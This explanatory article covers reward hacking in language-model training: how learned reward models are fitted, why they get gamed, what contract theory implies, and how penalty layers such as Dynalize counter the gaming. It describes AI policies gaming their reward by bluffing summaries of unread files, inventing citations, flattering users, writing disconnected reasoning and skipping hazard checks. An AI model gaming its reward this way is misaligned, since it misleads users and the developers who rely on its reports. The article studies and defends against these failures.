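# Layered reward signals as a defence against gaming of learned reward models in AI training

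## How a learned reward model is trained and how it comes to be gamed

Reward modelling is a way of training an AI system for work whose quality nobody can express as a formula. Developers collect judgements of the system's outputs, train a second model, called a *learned reward model*, to predict those judgements, and then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The technique became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and remains one stage in training large language models, the systems behind chat assistants.

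The reward model's scores only approximate what developers want, so a language model can learn to raise its score without improving its work. It might write longer answers, sound more certain than the evidence allows or flatter the user. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, or gaming. Developers respond by adding *layers* of other signals and constraints to the score, such as penalties for known tricks and scores from a second model. How much protection a layer gives depends largely on whether it supplies new information about the work or only restrains training.

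### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then gather comparisons, in which a judge marks the better of two responses to the same request, and fit a reward model to them. Last, they train the language model by reinforcement learning, which here means trial and error guided by the reward model's scores.

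Human judgement is expensive, so some developers use a strong language model as the judge instead. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) cites work in which this performed about as well as human feedback. Human judgement is itself an imperfect standard, since the usual rate of agreement between annotators is 60 to 75 per cent, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023).

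The reward model is typically a language model with its last stage replaced, so that it outputs one number instead of a next word. The Bradley-Terry formula, an older statistical model of pairwise contests, links that number to the comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being the judge's choice. A response that leads by one point has a probability of 73 per cent, and one that leads by two points has 88 per cent. The loss for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the judge's actual choice. This loss is 0.31 if the preferred response leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point. The fitting procedure adjusts the model to reduce the total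 loss over all comparisons.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response's score changes nothing. A high score therefore means that a response is better than the alternatives, not that it is good enough. The comparison also doesn't record why the judge chose one response over the other, or whether they checked anything. If judges tend to pick the more fluent of two answers without checking its claims, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will reward fluency.

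### From a score to a changed model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*. It assigns a probability to each possible response. A *rollout* is one response sampled from the policy, or one whole attempt at a task. The reward model scores the rollouts, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Training needs a baseline score to judge whether a response is better than expected. PPO, an older algorithm, trains an extra network to estimate that score. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the extra network. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same question and uses their average score as the baseline. A response's *advantage* is its reward minus that average, which GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training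 makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of an attached forty-page report, and the policy has a tool for opening files. Four rollouts receive these (invented) scores, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.24:

| What happened in the rollout | Score | Advantage | Divided by standard deviation |
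|---|---|---|---|
| Opened nothing, and the response states this | 2 | −3 | −1.34 |
| Read ten pages, and the response states where it stopped | 4 | −1 | −0.45 |
| Read all forty pages; careful summary with caveats | 6 | +1 | +0.45 |
| Read only the title; confident summary of the whole | 8 | +3 | +1.34 |

The standard deviation here divides by the number of responses, as in the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), though conventions differ (*OR Else*, 2026). Dividing by one less than the number of responses would shrink the magnitudes in the last column to 1.16 and 0.39 without changing their signs.

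The summary written without reading the source is reinforced three times as strongly as the careful one. A sensible user might well prefer the partial but candid answer to an invented one, but training makes it less likely because its score fell below the group average, which the invented summary helped to raise. In the basic form of GRPO, every word of a response receives the same advantage, so training reinforces the made-up findings along with the good prose around them. If all four rollouts had been confident inventions with equal scores, every advantage would be zero, so training on them would do nothing to correct the habit of inventing findings.

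### What counts as reward hacking

Training maximises a score called the *proxy reward*, which stands in for the *true reward*, the quality the developer wants. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, which occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance by the true reward. The paper calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

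Their example is a household robot with three rooms to clean, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower with the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable. It gives one point for cleaning the attic alone and none for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner values the attic at one point and the other two rooms at two. Omitting things from a proxy is harmless only if their combined value is no greater than that of any single thing the proxy rewards.

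Across the full set of policies that choose by probability, as language models do, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. A learned reward model that is useful but imperfect will therefore always rank some worse policy above some better one. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is strict, because a pair counts as hackable if such a policy exists, even if training would never reach it. They also show that for any finite set of policies, some non-trivial pair of rewards is unhackable, which gives a theoretical reason for layers that narrow the range of policies training can reach.

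*Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking only when its true reward falls below that of the base policy. Under that definition, a model that improves on the base policy and then loses half the improvement to gaming is not reward hacking. A looser usage covers any stretch of training in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward stalls or falls. This usage is probably more practical for a developer deciding when to stop training.

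### The overoptimisation curve

Studying how a reward model's scores diverge from human judgement requires measuring both, but having people judge every output is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead replaced the human judge with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised against the proxies and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout.

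The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose with it for a while, peaked and came down. Gao and colleagues plotted the curves against d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

and for best-of-n sampling, where one draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, it followed d (α − βd). The coefficient α describes how fast optimisation pays at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the gain. The best-of-n curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the policy is back where it started. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less of a decline, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely improved on chance.

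Random error in the proxy alone would not produce this shape. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the gold score, but by half the expected amount. A fall requires another kind of error, such as regions of unusual text that the proxy systematically scores too highly and that optimisation steers the model towards.

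The experiment used models of the GPT-3 generation and a gold model in place of human judges, but the curve has kept its shape in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters to study how the height of the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the height grew roughly with the square root of log M, which increases by only about 40 per cent over that range. The exact form is uncertain because plain log M fits equally well in some of their settings, but growth in proportion to M or its square root fits far worse. They selected and reweighted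 samples from a fixed model and did not train a policy. If the finding carries over to training, collecting more comparisons of the same sort will improve protection against gaming only slowly.

### What the score leaves out

Some gaming is obvious to anyone who reads the output. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that it endorsed a user's claim to be a god and a prophet. Lambert connects this kind of failure with preference data that gives too much weight to support and confidence. A better-trained scorer could detect the fault in that response.

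The summary of the unread report is a harder case. The reward model takes in only the request and the response, so care taken, sources opened and shortcuts used affect the score only if they show in the text. This unobserved work is called *hidden effort*, and economists study a similar problem in which an employer pays for results but cannot watch the work. A colleague who skims the title of a document and talks fluently about it in a meeting will get away with it if nobody else there has read it. A judge who has not read the forty pages is just as poorly placed to notice a bluffed summary, and so is a reward model fitted to that judge's choices.

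Invented references show the same gap. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes the proxy as an answer that looks sourced and the objective as one that is sourced. The difference becomes visible only when someone looks up the sources, a laborious step that is usually skipped when preferences are collected. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, makes a similar point about explanations: when the evaluator rewards answers that look logical, a confident fake explanation earns a higher reward than an admission of uncertainty.

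An obvious remedy is to score the working as well as the answer, and process reward models do this by scoring each step of the reasoning. But the policy writes the steps too, and the survey describes models that learned to produce plausible steps with no real connection to the final answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that process rewards are easier to hack when developers specify them badly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques, with a process reward for similarity to human critiques. Late in training, the model began repeating identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward, for reaching the right verdict, fell. The researchers fixed this by instructing the similarity checker to look for repetition first.

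That patch is a small layer, aimed at one trick. The main kinds differ in what they have access to:

| Layer and what it observes | When it acts | New information about quality, or restraint only |
|---|---|---|
| **Penalty**: signs of a known trick, in the response or in logs of the work | On each rollout, before the policy changes | New information, but only about tricks the detector covers |
| **Second scorer**: usually the same response, through a different model | On each rollout | Some new information, where the scorers' errors differ |
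| **Constraint with an adjustable weight**: a further measure, such as harmfulness, against a set limit | Throughout training; the weight rises when the policy breaches the limit | The measure may inform; the weight restrains |
| **Limit on policy change**: the policy's response probabilities beside those of the *reference policy*, the model before this stage of training | At each update | Restraint only |
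| **Judgement by consequences**: what happens, or what a simulation predicts, once someone follows the advice | After the outcome | New information, as good as the record or simulation of the outcome |
| **Self-report**: the model's own account of how it produced the response, with a separate reward for honesty | After the main response | New information, if the account is true |

The most common of these is a KL penalty, which most implementations as of 2026 use to hold the policy near the reference policy, according to Lambert. The penalty adds no information about quality, because it depends on how probable a response was before and after training, not on the file log. In the example of the four summaries, it would slow the drift towards the invented one, but it would slow a drift towards the careful one just as readily if that one were further from the reference policy.

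## What economic theory says about rewarding work that cannot be observed

Hidden effort is a familiar problem in employment and insurance. A shop owner can count sales but can't listen to every conversation with a customer, and an insurer may not know whether a householder locked the door before a burglary. Economists call the party who wants the work done the *principal* and the party who does it the *agent*. When the agent's effort is hidden and the principal can reward only its visible results, they call the problem *moral hazard*.

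In AI training, the developer corresponds to the principal, the policy to the agent, and the reward to the pay. The comparison is loose in places, but the theory is fairly precise about when an extra signal helps and when it makes some other part of the work worse.

### When an extra signal helps

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considered a principal who already pays by results and could also take account of some further signal, such as a supervisor's report. He proved that the signal can make both parties better off if and only if it carries information about the agent's effort that the results lack. Economists call this the *informativeness principle*. If x is the result, y the further signal and a the agent's effort, the signal is worthless when the joint probability of x and y splits into two factors:

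f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a)

Effort appears only in the second factor, which doesn't contain y. Anyone who knows x therefore learns nothing more about a from y.

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), illustrates the principle with burglary insurance. If precautions change the chance of a break-in but not the amount that burglars take, a break-in is evidence of carelessness, but the size of the loss adds no further evidence. The best contract therefore charges the householder a fixed sum after any break-in and covers the rest of the loss, however large.

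Information about luck can be as useful as information about effort. The 1979 paper describes a repairman whose care affects how long a machine runs, although the machine can also fail because of a part he doesn't control. An employer who finds out which part broke can pay the repairman more when it was the part outside his control. GRPO's group average is useful in AI training for a similar reason. A question that is hard for one rollout is hard for the others too, so subtracting the average removes much of the effect of difficulty from the reward. However, the average gives no information about which rollouts involved real work.

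Even a very noisy signal has some value if it costs nothing to collect. Holmström notes that a principal can save money by collecting the signal only after bad results, or at random. But the informativeness principle doesn't determine how much a signal is worth, and it can fail if the principal uses only simple contracts, such as a fixed rate per unit. This caveat applies to AI training when a developer adds a second score with a fixed weight, which is such a contract. The original proof also covers only small changes in effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a condition that also covers large ones, such as not opening the file at all.

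*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) restates a 1991 result by Hermalin and Katz that payments can induce an action unless some mixture of other actions produces the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, and takes less effort from the agent. If bluffing produces the same summaries as reading, with the same probabilities and less effort, then no reward based only on the summary can make reading the better choice, even if the developer raises, rescales or caps it. A log of opened files can help distinguish reading from bluffing, at least until the policy learns to open the file and ignore its contents.

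### Strong rewards for the part that gets measured

Most jobs involve several tasks, and some are easier to measure than others. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that strong rewards for the measured tasks can draw effort away from the rest. Holmström's lecture uses the example of a salesperson who affects both the number of sales, which the firm can count exactly, and the firm's reputation, which it can gauge only from patchy customer feedback. If time spent on one task leaves less for the other, a commission equal to the full value of each sale is too high.

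The firm can respond by also paying for reputation, even if it can only measure it poorly, or by cutting the commission on sales. The cut works because the salesperson then gives up less commission for each hour spent on reputation. Cutting the commission to zero is best when the two tasks compete for the same hours, reputation is essential but nobody can measure it, and the salesperson would do some work without a commission. This is true even if the firm can count sales perfectly.

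*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) examines measures that reward the wrong mix of activities. In Holmström's version, the agent can put effort e₁ into real work or effort e₂ into manipulation. The principal values only e₁, but the measure records e₁ + e₂. Although this measure has no noise, the agent still manipulates it when paid for it, and does so more as the rate of pay rises.

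Holmström's example is Wells Fargo, an American bank that set demanding sales targets for its branch managers and measured their performance daily. Some managers opened accounts for customers without their knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

Baker's case matches reward hacking more closely, because the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues observed also depends on systematic error rather than noise. Collecting more comparisons from the same judges won't remove an error they share.

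### When a scoring rule can bring out real work

Combining two imperfect measures can sometimes encourage the intended work when either measure alone would encourage gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, give the example of a teacher who wants students to study but sees only a test mark and a homework mark. An hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, or 4 in total. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test mark alone, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 to the homework mark alone.

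If the teacher grades only the test, cheating earns 3 points an hour and studying earns 2. If the teacher adds the two marks together, studying earns 4 points an hour because it raises both marks by 2, while each form of cheating still earns 3 because it raises only one.

The trick fails if cheating earns points quickly enough. At 5 points an hour, a student could match an hour of study with 24 minutes of cheating on the test and 24 minutes of copying homework, and have 12 minutes left over. No choice of weights would then make studying worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that a scoring rule can induce a given pattern of effort only if the agent can't swap it for a combination that takes less effort and scores at least as well on every measure. If any rule that never penalises a higher mark can induce that pattern, so can some weighted sum of the marks.

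Suppose a developer scores summaries of a report on how many topics they cover and on whether their quotations appear in the report. Generic headings might raise the first score and sentences copied at random might raise the second, but reading the report helps with both, so adding the scores together could favour reading. It could not if a single trick raised both scores. For example, if the trick earned 3 points an hour on each measure and reading earned 4 points an hour in total, 40 minutes of the trick would earn as much as an hour of reading. A second scorer therefore needs different weaknesses from the first, because one with the same weaknesses adds very little.

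These calculations assume that the evaluator knows how every kind of effort affects every measure. Developers rarely know this, because new hacks are often ones that nobody had listed. Keeping the rule secret does not solve the problem either. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that the agent can infer the rule from the resulting decisions. A policy in training receives thousands of scores to learn from. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) uses a related model and finds that agents unsure of the rule favour features with high expected importance and low uncertainty, which may not be the ones the principal cares about.

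### A model of reward hacking in language models

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multi-task theory to AI training. It divides the quality of an output into N dimensions, of which the evaluation covers only K. The policy spreads a fixed amount of effort over all N, with diminishing returns in each. The developer values dimension i at wᵢ, and the evaluation rewards each dimension i that it covers at rᵢ.

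The policy behaves as if it gave each dimension an *effective weight*:

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers the dimension
- (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not

Wang and Huang call λ the *alignment gap*. It lies between 0 and 1 and describes how far the evaluation drives the policy's behaviour, rather than the developer's own values, which the policy is supposed to have partly absorbed. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing the policy's behaviour with and without evaluation. A dimension's *distortion index* is its effective weight divided by its true value wᵢ. All the unmeasured dimensions share the lowest index, 1 − λ.

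Suppose fluency, coverage of topics and care in checking claims against the file are equally valuable dimensions of a summary. Suppose also that output in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it, the total effort budget is 1 and the alignment gap is 0.8. The policy's best choice is then to divide effort among the dimensions in proportion to the squares of their effective weights.

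| What the evaluation rewards | Effective weights | Shares of effort | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal allocation, for comparison | Equal | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 1.73 |
| Fluency only, at weight 1 | 1.0, 0.2, 0.2 | 92.6%, 3.7%, 3.7% | 1.35 |
| Fluency at 1 and coverage at 0.5 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 | 71.4%, 25.7%, 2.9% | 1.52 |
| Fluency only, at weight 0.5 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 81.8%, 9.1%, 9.1% | 1.51 |

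Adding a reward for coverage raises the total value from 1.35 to 1.52, but it reduces the effort spent on checking from 3.7 to 2.9 per cent, because coverage now draws on the same budget. A developer who looked only at the two rewarded dimensions, or at overall quality, would miss the decline.

The overall gain isn't guaranteed either. If checking were worth five times as much as each of the other dimensions, the same extra reward would cut the effort spent on checking from 49 to 42 per cent and lower the total value from 4.34 to 4.30. A layer can therefore give accurate new information about one part of the work and still leave the developer worse off.

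The last row of the table corresponds to cutting the commission. Halving the reward for fluency does almost as well as adding a measure of coverage, and it more than doubles the effort spent on checking. But the model makes weak rewards look better than they are. As the reward shrinks towards zero, the allocation of effort approaches the ideal one, because the policy is assumed to lean towards the right balance already and to spend its whole budget whatever the reward. If those assumptions held, there would be little reason to train the policy at all.

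Wang and Huang's main result, Proposition 1, is that the policy never gives an unmeasured dimension more than its ideal share of effort, and that total value always falls short of the best possible. The proof uses the fact that only relative weights matter when the budget is fixed. Unmeasured dimensions have the lowest ratio of effective weight to true value. Suppose the policy gave one of them more than its ideal share. At the policy's optimum, the last unit of effort must bring the same return in every dimension. Diminishing returns would make that return so low that every other dimension would also have to receive more than its ideal share. Total effort would then exceed the budget, which is impossible.

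The distortion index is less reliable than the proposition. According to the paper, a measured dimension receives too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. But if fluency alone has a reward of 0.9, its index is 0.92, and it receives 91 per cent of the effort when the ideal is 33 per cent. The paper should compare each index with the other indices, not with 1. In this example, a dimension receives too much effort if its index is above about 0.56. Ranking dimensions by their indices still works when they are equally valuable and equally hard to produce.

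The paper also proposes computing the index before deployment by measuring how the reward model's score responds to each dimension. This is difficult because a reward model takes in text and has no separate input for a quality such as accuracy. The developer would need pairs of responses that differ in only one quality. It might be impossible to build such pairs for hidden effort, which may leave no trace in the text.

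### How inevitable is the distortion?

Wang and Huang describe reward hacking as a structural equilibrium rather than a correctable bug. Their Proposition 1 rests on four axioms: quality has at least two dimensions, the evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality, the policy responds to evaluation, and the policy has finite resources. They intend these axioms to be undeniable, and each is nearly so when considered alone.

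But the axioms alone don't imply the result. A single score equal to the developer's true total value would satisfy all four, since it compresses three dimensions into one number, and a policy that maximised it would choose the ideal allocation. The distortion comes from a further assumption, built into the effective weights, that the evaluation rewards some dimensions and completely ignores the others. Wang and Huang reply to a similar objection, correctly, that a single score controls only one direction in the space of qualities, but that is enough if the score weights the qualities as the developer does.

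So the proposition shows only that if an evaluation omits something the developer values, and the policy responds to the evaluation, the omitted thing will get less than its share. This is still a serious problem for learned reward models, which do omit hidden effort. Skalse and colleagues reached a comparable conclusion without dividing quality into dimensions, by proving that nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable in principle.

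An inevitable loss can still be small. In the example with a reward for fluency alone, the loss is 22 per cent of the best possible value when the alignment gap is 0.8, and about 0.1 per cent when the gap is 0.1. The paper reports no experiments, so it does not show which figure is closer to the loss in any real system.

A second proposition concerns policies that use tools, such as file readers and web browsers. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. A developer who could run only five checks per tool would cover 91 per cent of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10 per cent with 100.

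The counting is sound, but many of those interactions may hardly matter. Wang and Huang then infer that the distortion must grow as coverage shrinks, but Proposition 1, which they cite, doesn't establish this. The case in which checking is worth five times as much is a counterexample, because wider coverage lowers the total value there. Their prediction that the same model will neglect unmeasured qualities more when it has more tools is plausible and testable, but unconfirmed.

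### Where the comparison with a worker breaks down

A trained policy receives no wage and has no taste for leisure. Training changes its parameters to make some responses more likely, rather than offering it a bargain it could refuse. If it skims a report, that may be because rollouts in which it skimmed scored well, or because rollouts in which it read everything were too rare for training to reinforce, but not because it is saving itself trouble. Wang and Huang accept this and claim only that the policy behaves *as if* it were allocating effort. This position is common in economics, but it leaves "effort" without a direct measurement. Tokens or tool calls could stand in for it, though a policy can use many of either without doing careful work.

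The difference affects the informativeness principle most. In Holmström's model, a better signal is valuable because workers dislike risk, and a pay scheme that tracks effort more closely exposes them to less bad luck. Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that monitoring has no benefit when the agent is indifferent to risk, because the agent can pay the employer a fixed fee and keep the whole result, good or bad. A policy trained to maximise its average reward resembles that agent, which might suggest that extra signals are useless in AI training.

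The fixed-fee arrangement requires a result that both sides can observe, but the developer of a chat assistant sees only a proxy for the result. The new signal is useful because it corrects that proxy, regardless of anyone's exposure to risk. The multi-task results therefore apply better here than the original principle does, although the principle's test for redundant signals remains useful.

In AI training, the closest equivalent to a cost of effort may be improbability. With a KL penalty, a response that was rare under the reference policy needs a larger reward to become common. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, start from the known formula for the optimal policy under this penalty and ask which reward a developer should choose. In their example, a model initially gives a politically slanted answer 90 per cent of the time and a neutral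 one 10 per cent of the time, and the user values these at 1 and 2. Training on the user's true values raises the neutral answer to only 23 per cent, while training on exaggerated values of 0 and 3 raises it to 69 per cent.

An employer could rarely make that calculation, because nobody has a formula for how a salesperson will respond to a bonus. The calculation also depends on knowing the user's true values. If the reward model is wrong about which answer is better, exaggeration makes the damage worse, which is partly why Wang and colleagues cap the reward.

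Developers have other advantages over employers. They can copy a policy, train one copy with a new layer and another without it, and compare the two on a held-out evaluation. They can run the same request a hundred times and record every file the policy opens. They can also test the reward model on altered responses to see what it rewards. Much of the hidden effort is therefore hidden because observing it is expensive. In those cases, the economic results are best read as a guide to which kinds of observation to spend money on.

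In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested whether language models respond to hidden-effort incentives as the theory predicts. In his text game, each agent could earn a private reward or pay to uncover a hazard that threatened a partner. In theory, a self-interested agent should pay once its share of the team's reward exceeds 0.35 plus the cost of looking. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra switched to paying close to that point, with average errors of 0.013 to 0.030. Anthropic's Fable 5 instead paid in 97.9 per cent of the cases in which doing so lowered its own payoff, although it had worked out the payoffs correctly.

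These models were responding to incentives described in a prompt, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how training against a reward model would change them. In a part of the study closer to such training, Malenfant used an automatic optimiser to rewrite the instructions given to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to raise its score in the game. The team's success rate rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while the share of cases in which agents paid to look fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. The new instructions exploited the fact that the option with the highest stated value was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant changed this pattern, success fell to 12.5 per cent and then to zero. The score depended on the final choice, so the optimiser could raise it without producing the checking that the game was meant to elicit.

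### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, approach the same problem through the law and economics of contracts. A contract is *incomplete* if it doesn't specify what the parties should do in every circumstance. Almost all contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything, can't afford to write it all down and can't always prove in court what happened. A reward function has gaps for much the same reasons.

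Human contracts work fairly well despite their gaps, since law and custom supply terms that nobody wrote. An office that hires someone to summarise reports doesn't need a clause against making up the contents. A policy trained only on a score lacks this background, except for what it absorbed in earlier training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI systems that can fill the gaps as people do, by drawing on the norms around a task.

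In Wang and Huang's terms, this means reducing the alignment gap instead of measuring more dimensions. They describe the two approaches as complements, but the sign in their formula makes them substitutes. In the three-dimension example, adding the reward for coverage raises total value by 0.17 when the alignment gap is 0.8, but by less than 0.001 when it is 0.1. Choosing the right layers therefore matters more when a policy has absorbed less of what its developer wants.

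## Penalties for detected gaming

A developer who has noticed a policy exploiting a weakness in its reward model can subtract points each time the exploit appears. The training reward then becomes

R = r − w × n

where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of faults that a detector finds in the rollout, and w, the *weight*, is the price of each fault. The detector may be a short program, a second language model that reads the response, or a classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. Any new information comes from the detector. The weight only determines how much that information counts.

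### When a penalty is large enough to deter

Suppose an exploit gains g points from the reward model. The detector flags a share d of the responses that use the exploit (the detection rate) and a share f of those that don't (the false-alarm rate). On average, penalties then cost the exploit w × d and honest work w × f, so honest work earns more if

w × (d − f) > g

Suppose an exploit gains 0.3 points, the penalty has a weight of 0.5, and the detector has a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. If the detector catches 80 per cent of exploits, using the exploit raises the expected penalty by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.35 points, which is enough to deter it. If the detector catches only 60 per cent, the expected penalty rises by 0.25 points, and the exploit still raises the total reward.

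A heavier weight can make up for a mediocre detector. At 60 per cent detection, any weight above 0.6 would be enough. But no weight will work if the detector flags honest work as often as exploits, because the penalty then lowers both rewards equally. Such a detector fails Holmström's test, since its output gives no information about how the policy did the work. Heavier weights also make false alarms more harmful, since each one discourages the good parts of an honest response.

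The inequality compares the exploit with honest work, but GRPO compares each rollout with its group's average, so it can still reinforce an exploit that scores below honest work. In the earlier example, the four summaries scored 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the one that scored 8 was invented. Suppose a log of opened files exposes the invention, and a 3-point penalty lowers its score to 5, below the careful summary's 6. The penalty also lowers the group's average to 4.25, so the invented summary still has an advantage of +0.75 and training makes it more likely. The careful summary has an advantage of +1.75 and should eventually overtake it. To discourage the invention straight away, the penalty would have to exceed 4 points.

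Both calculations treat the detection rate as fixed. In practice it can fall during training, as the policy moves towards versions of the exploit that the detector misses.

### Fixed rules

The simplest detectors are rules that a short program can apply. Developers have long subtracted points for departures from a required format and for excessive length, because reward models often favour longer answers. These rules are easy to run and inspect, but they can encourage other exploits. A length penalty, for example, favours a short cheat over a long honest solution. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) lists length penalties among the methods that earlier experimenters used to get models to hack.

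Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tested penalties for two shortcuts in answering multiple-choice medical questions. They asked the policy to put its reasoning in one marked section and its answer in another, and gave 1 point for a correct answer in this format. Some responses gave the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, and others put the reasoning outside its section.

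For the bare answers, a program measured how closely the reasoning section resembled stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and subtracted up to half a point if the resemblance passed a threshold. For the misplaced reasoning, it counted the words before the reasoning section and subtracted a fixed amount if there were too many. Two small models, trained on 1,000 questions, gave mixed results:

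| Model and test questions | Violations without penalties | Violations with penalties | Accuracy without penalties | Accuracy with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, same exam | 23% | 5% | 34% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, other health questions | 45% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, same exam | 11% | 6% | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, other health questions | 32% | 36% | 20% | 15% |

Each test set had only 200 questions, so the smaller differences may be chance. A more basic problem is that Tarek and Beheshti counted violations with the same rules they had used to assign penalties, so a policy that learned to avoid the stock phrases without reasoning any more than before would count as a success. They also asked 15 people to compare responses, who chose the penalised Llama model's response more than five times as often as the alternative. But the alternative came from a Llama model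 with no further training, so the survey can't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the other training.

### Penalties that a language model writes during training

Fixed rules cover only the tricks that somebody has already noticed. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, introduced Dynalize, a method in which a language model looks for new tricks while training is under way. It works as follows:

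1. Every five training steps, a *proposer* model reads 32 recent rollouts, two from each of 16 groups. It also receives their reward-model scores, the signs of their advantages and the list of penalties already in force.
2. The proposer looks for flaws in the rollouts with positive advantages, since training already discourages the others. It describes each flaw as a rule that a judge could check on a single response. It must find the flaw in at least two groups.
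3. A further check discards any rule that duplicates an existing one. At most one new rule enters the *buffer*, the list of active penalties, at each proposal.
4. A smaller, faster model judges every rollout against all the active rules, and each broken rule costs 0.5 points.
5. The buffer retires a rule when none of the sampled rollouts breaks it any longer. The proposer can bring it back later.

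The proposer runs in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for it. It reads 32 responses together, so it can detect patterns across them that the reward model can't, because the reward model scores responses one at a time. Baldo and colleagues give the example of opening a reply with "Okay", which is harmless once but becomes a fault when most replies do it.

The method was tested on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in two tasks, with 200 training steps each. In clinical counselling, the policy wrote the next reply to a patient, and a reward model fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences scored it. In creative writing, the policy wrote short stories, and a reward model fitted to readers' preferences scored them. The held-out evaluations were MindEval, which rates counselling conversations with simulated patients from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which rates stories from 0 to 100.

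| Measure | Reward model alone | With Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling: reward-model score, end of training | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Counselling: MindEval, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling: MindEval, end of training | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Writing: reward-model score, end of training | 12.19 | 10.93 |
| Writing: EQ-Bench, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Writing: EQ-Bench, end of training | 56.0 | 60.8 |

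The end-of-training figures are averages over steps 150 to 200. In both tasks, the policy with the lower reward-model score produced the better work, as expected when training has overoptimised the reward model. Stopping training on the reward model alone at its best checkpoint would have closed part of the gap to the end-of-training average with Dynalize, recovering 0.30 of the 0.45 points in counselling and 2.9 of the 4.8 points in writing. However, a developer needs a reliable held-out evaluation to know when to stop.

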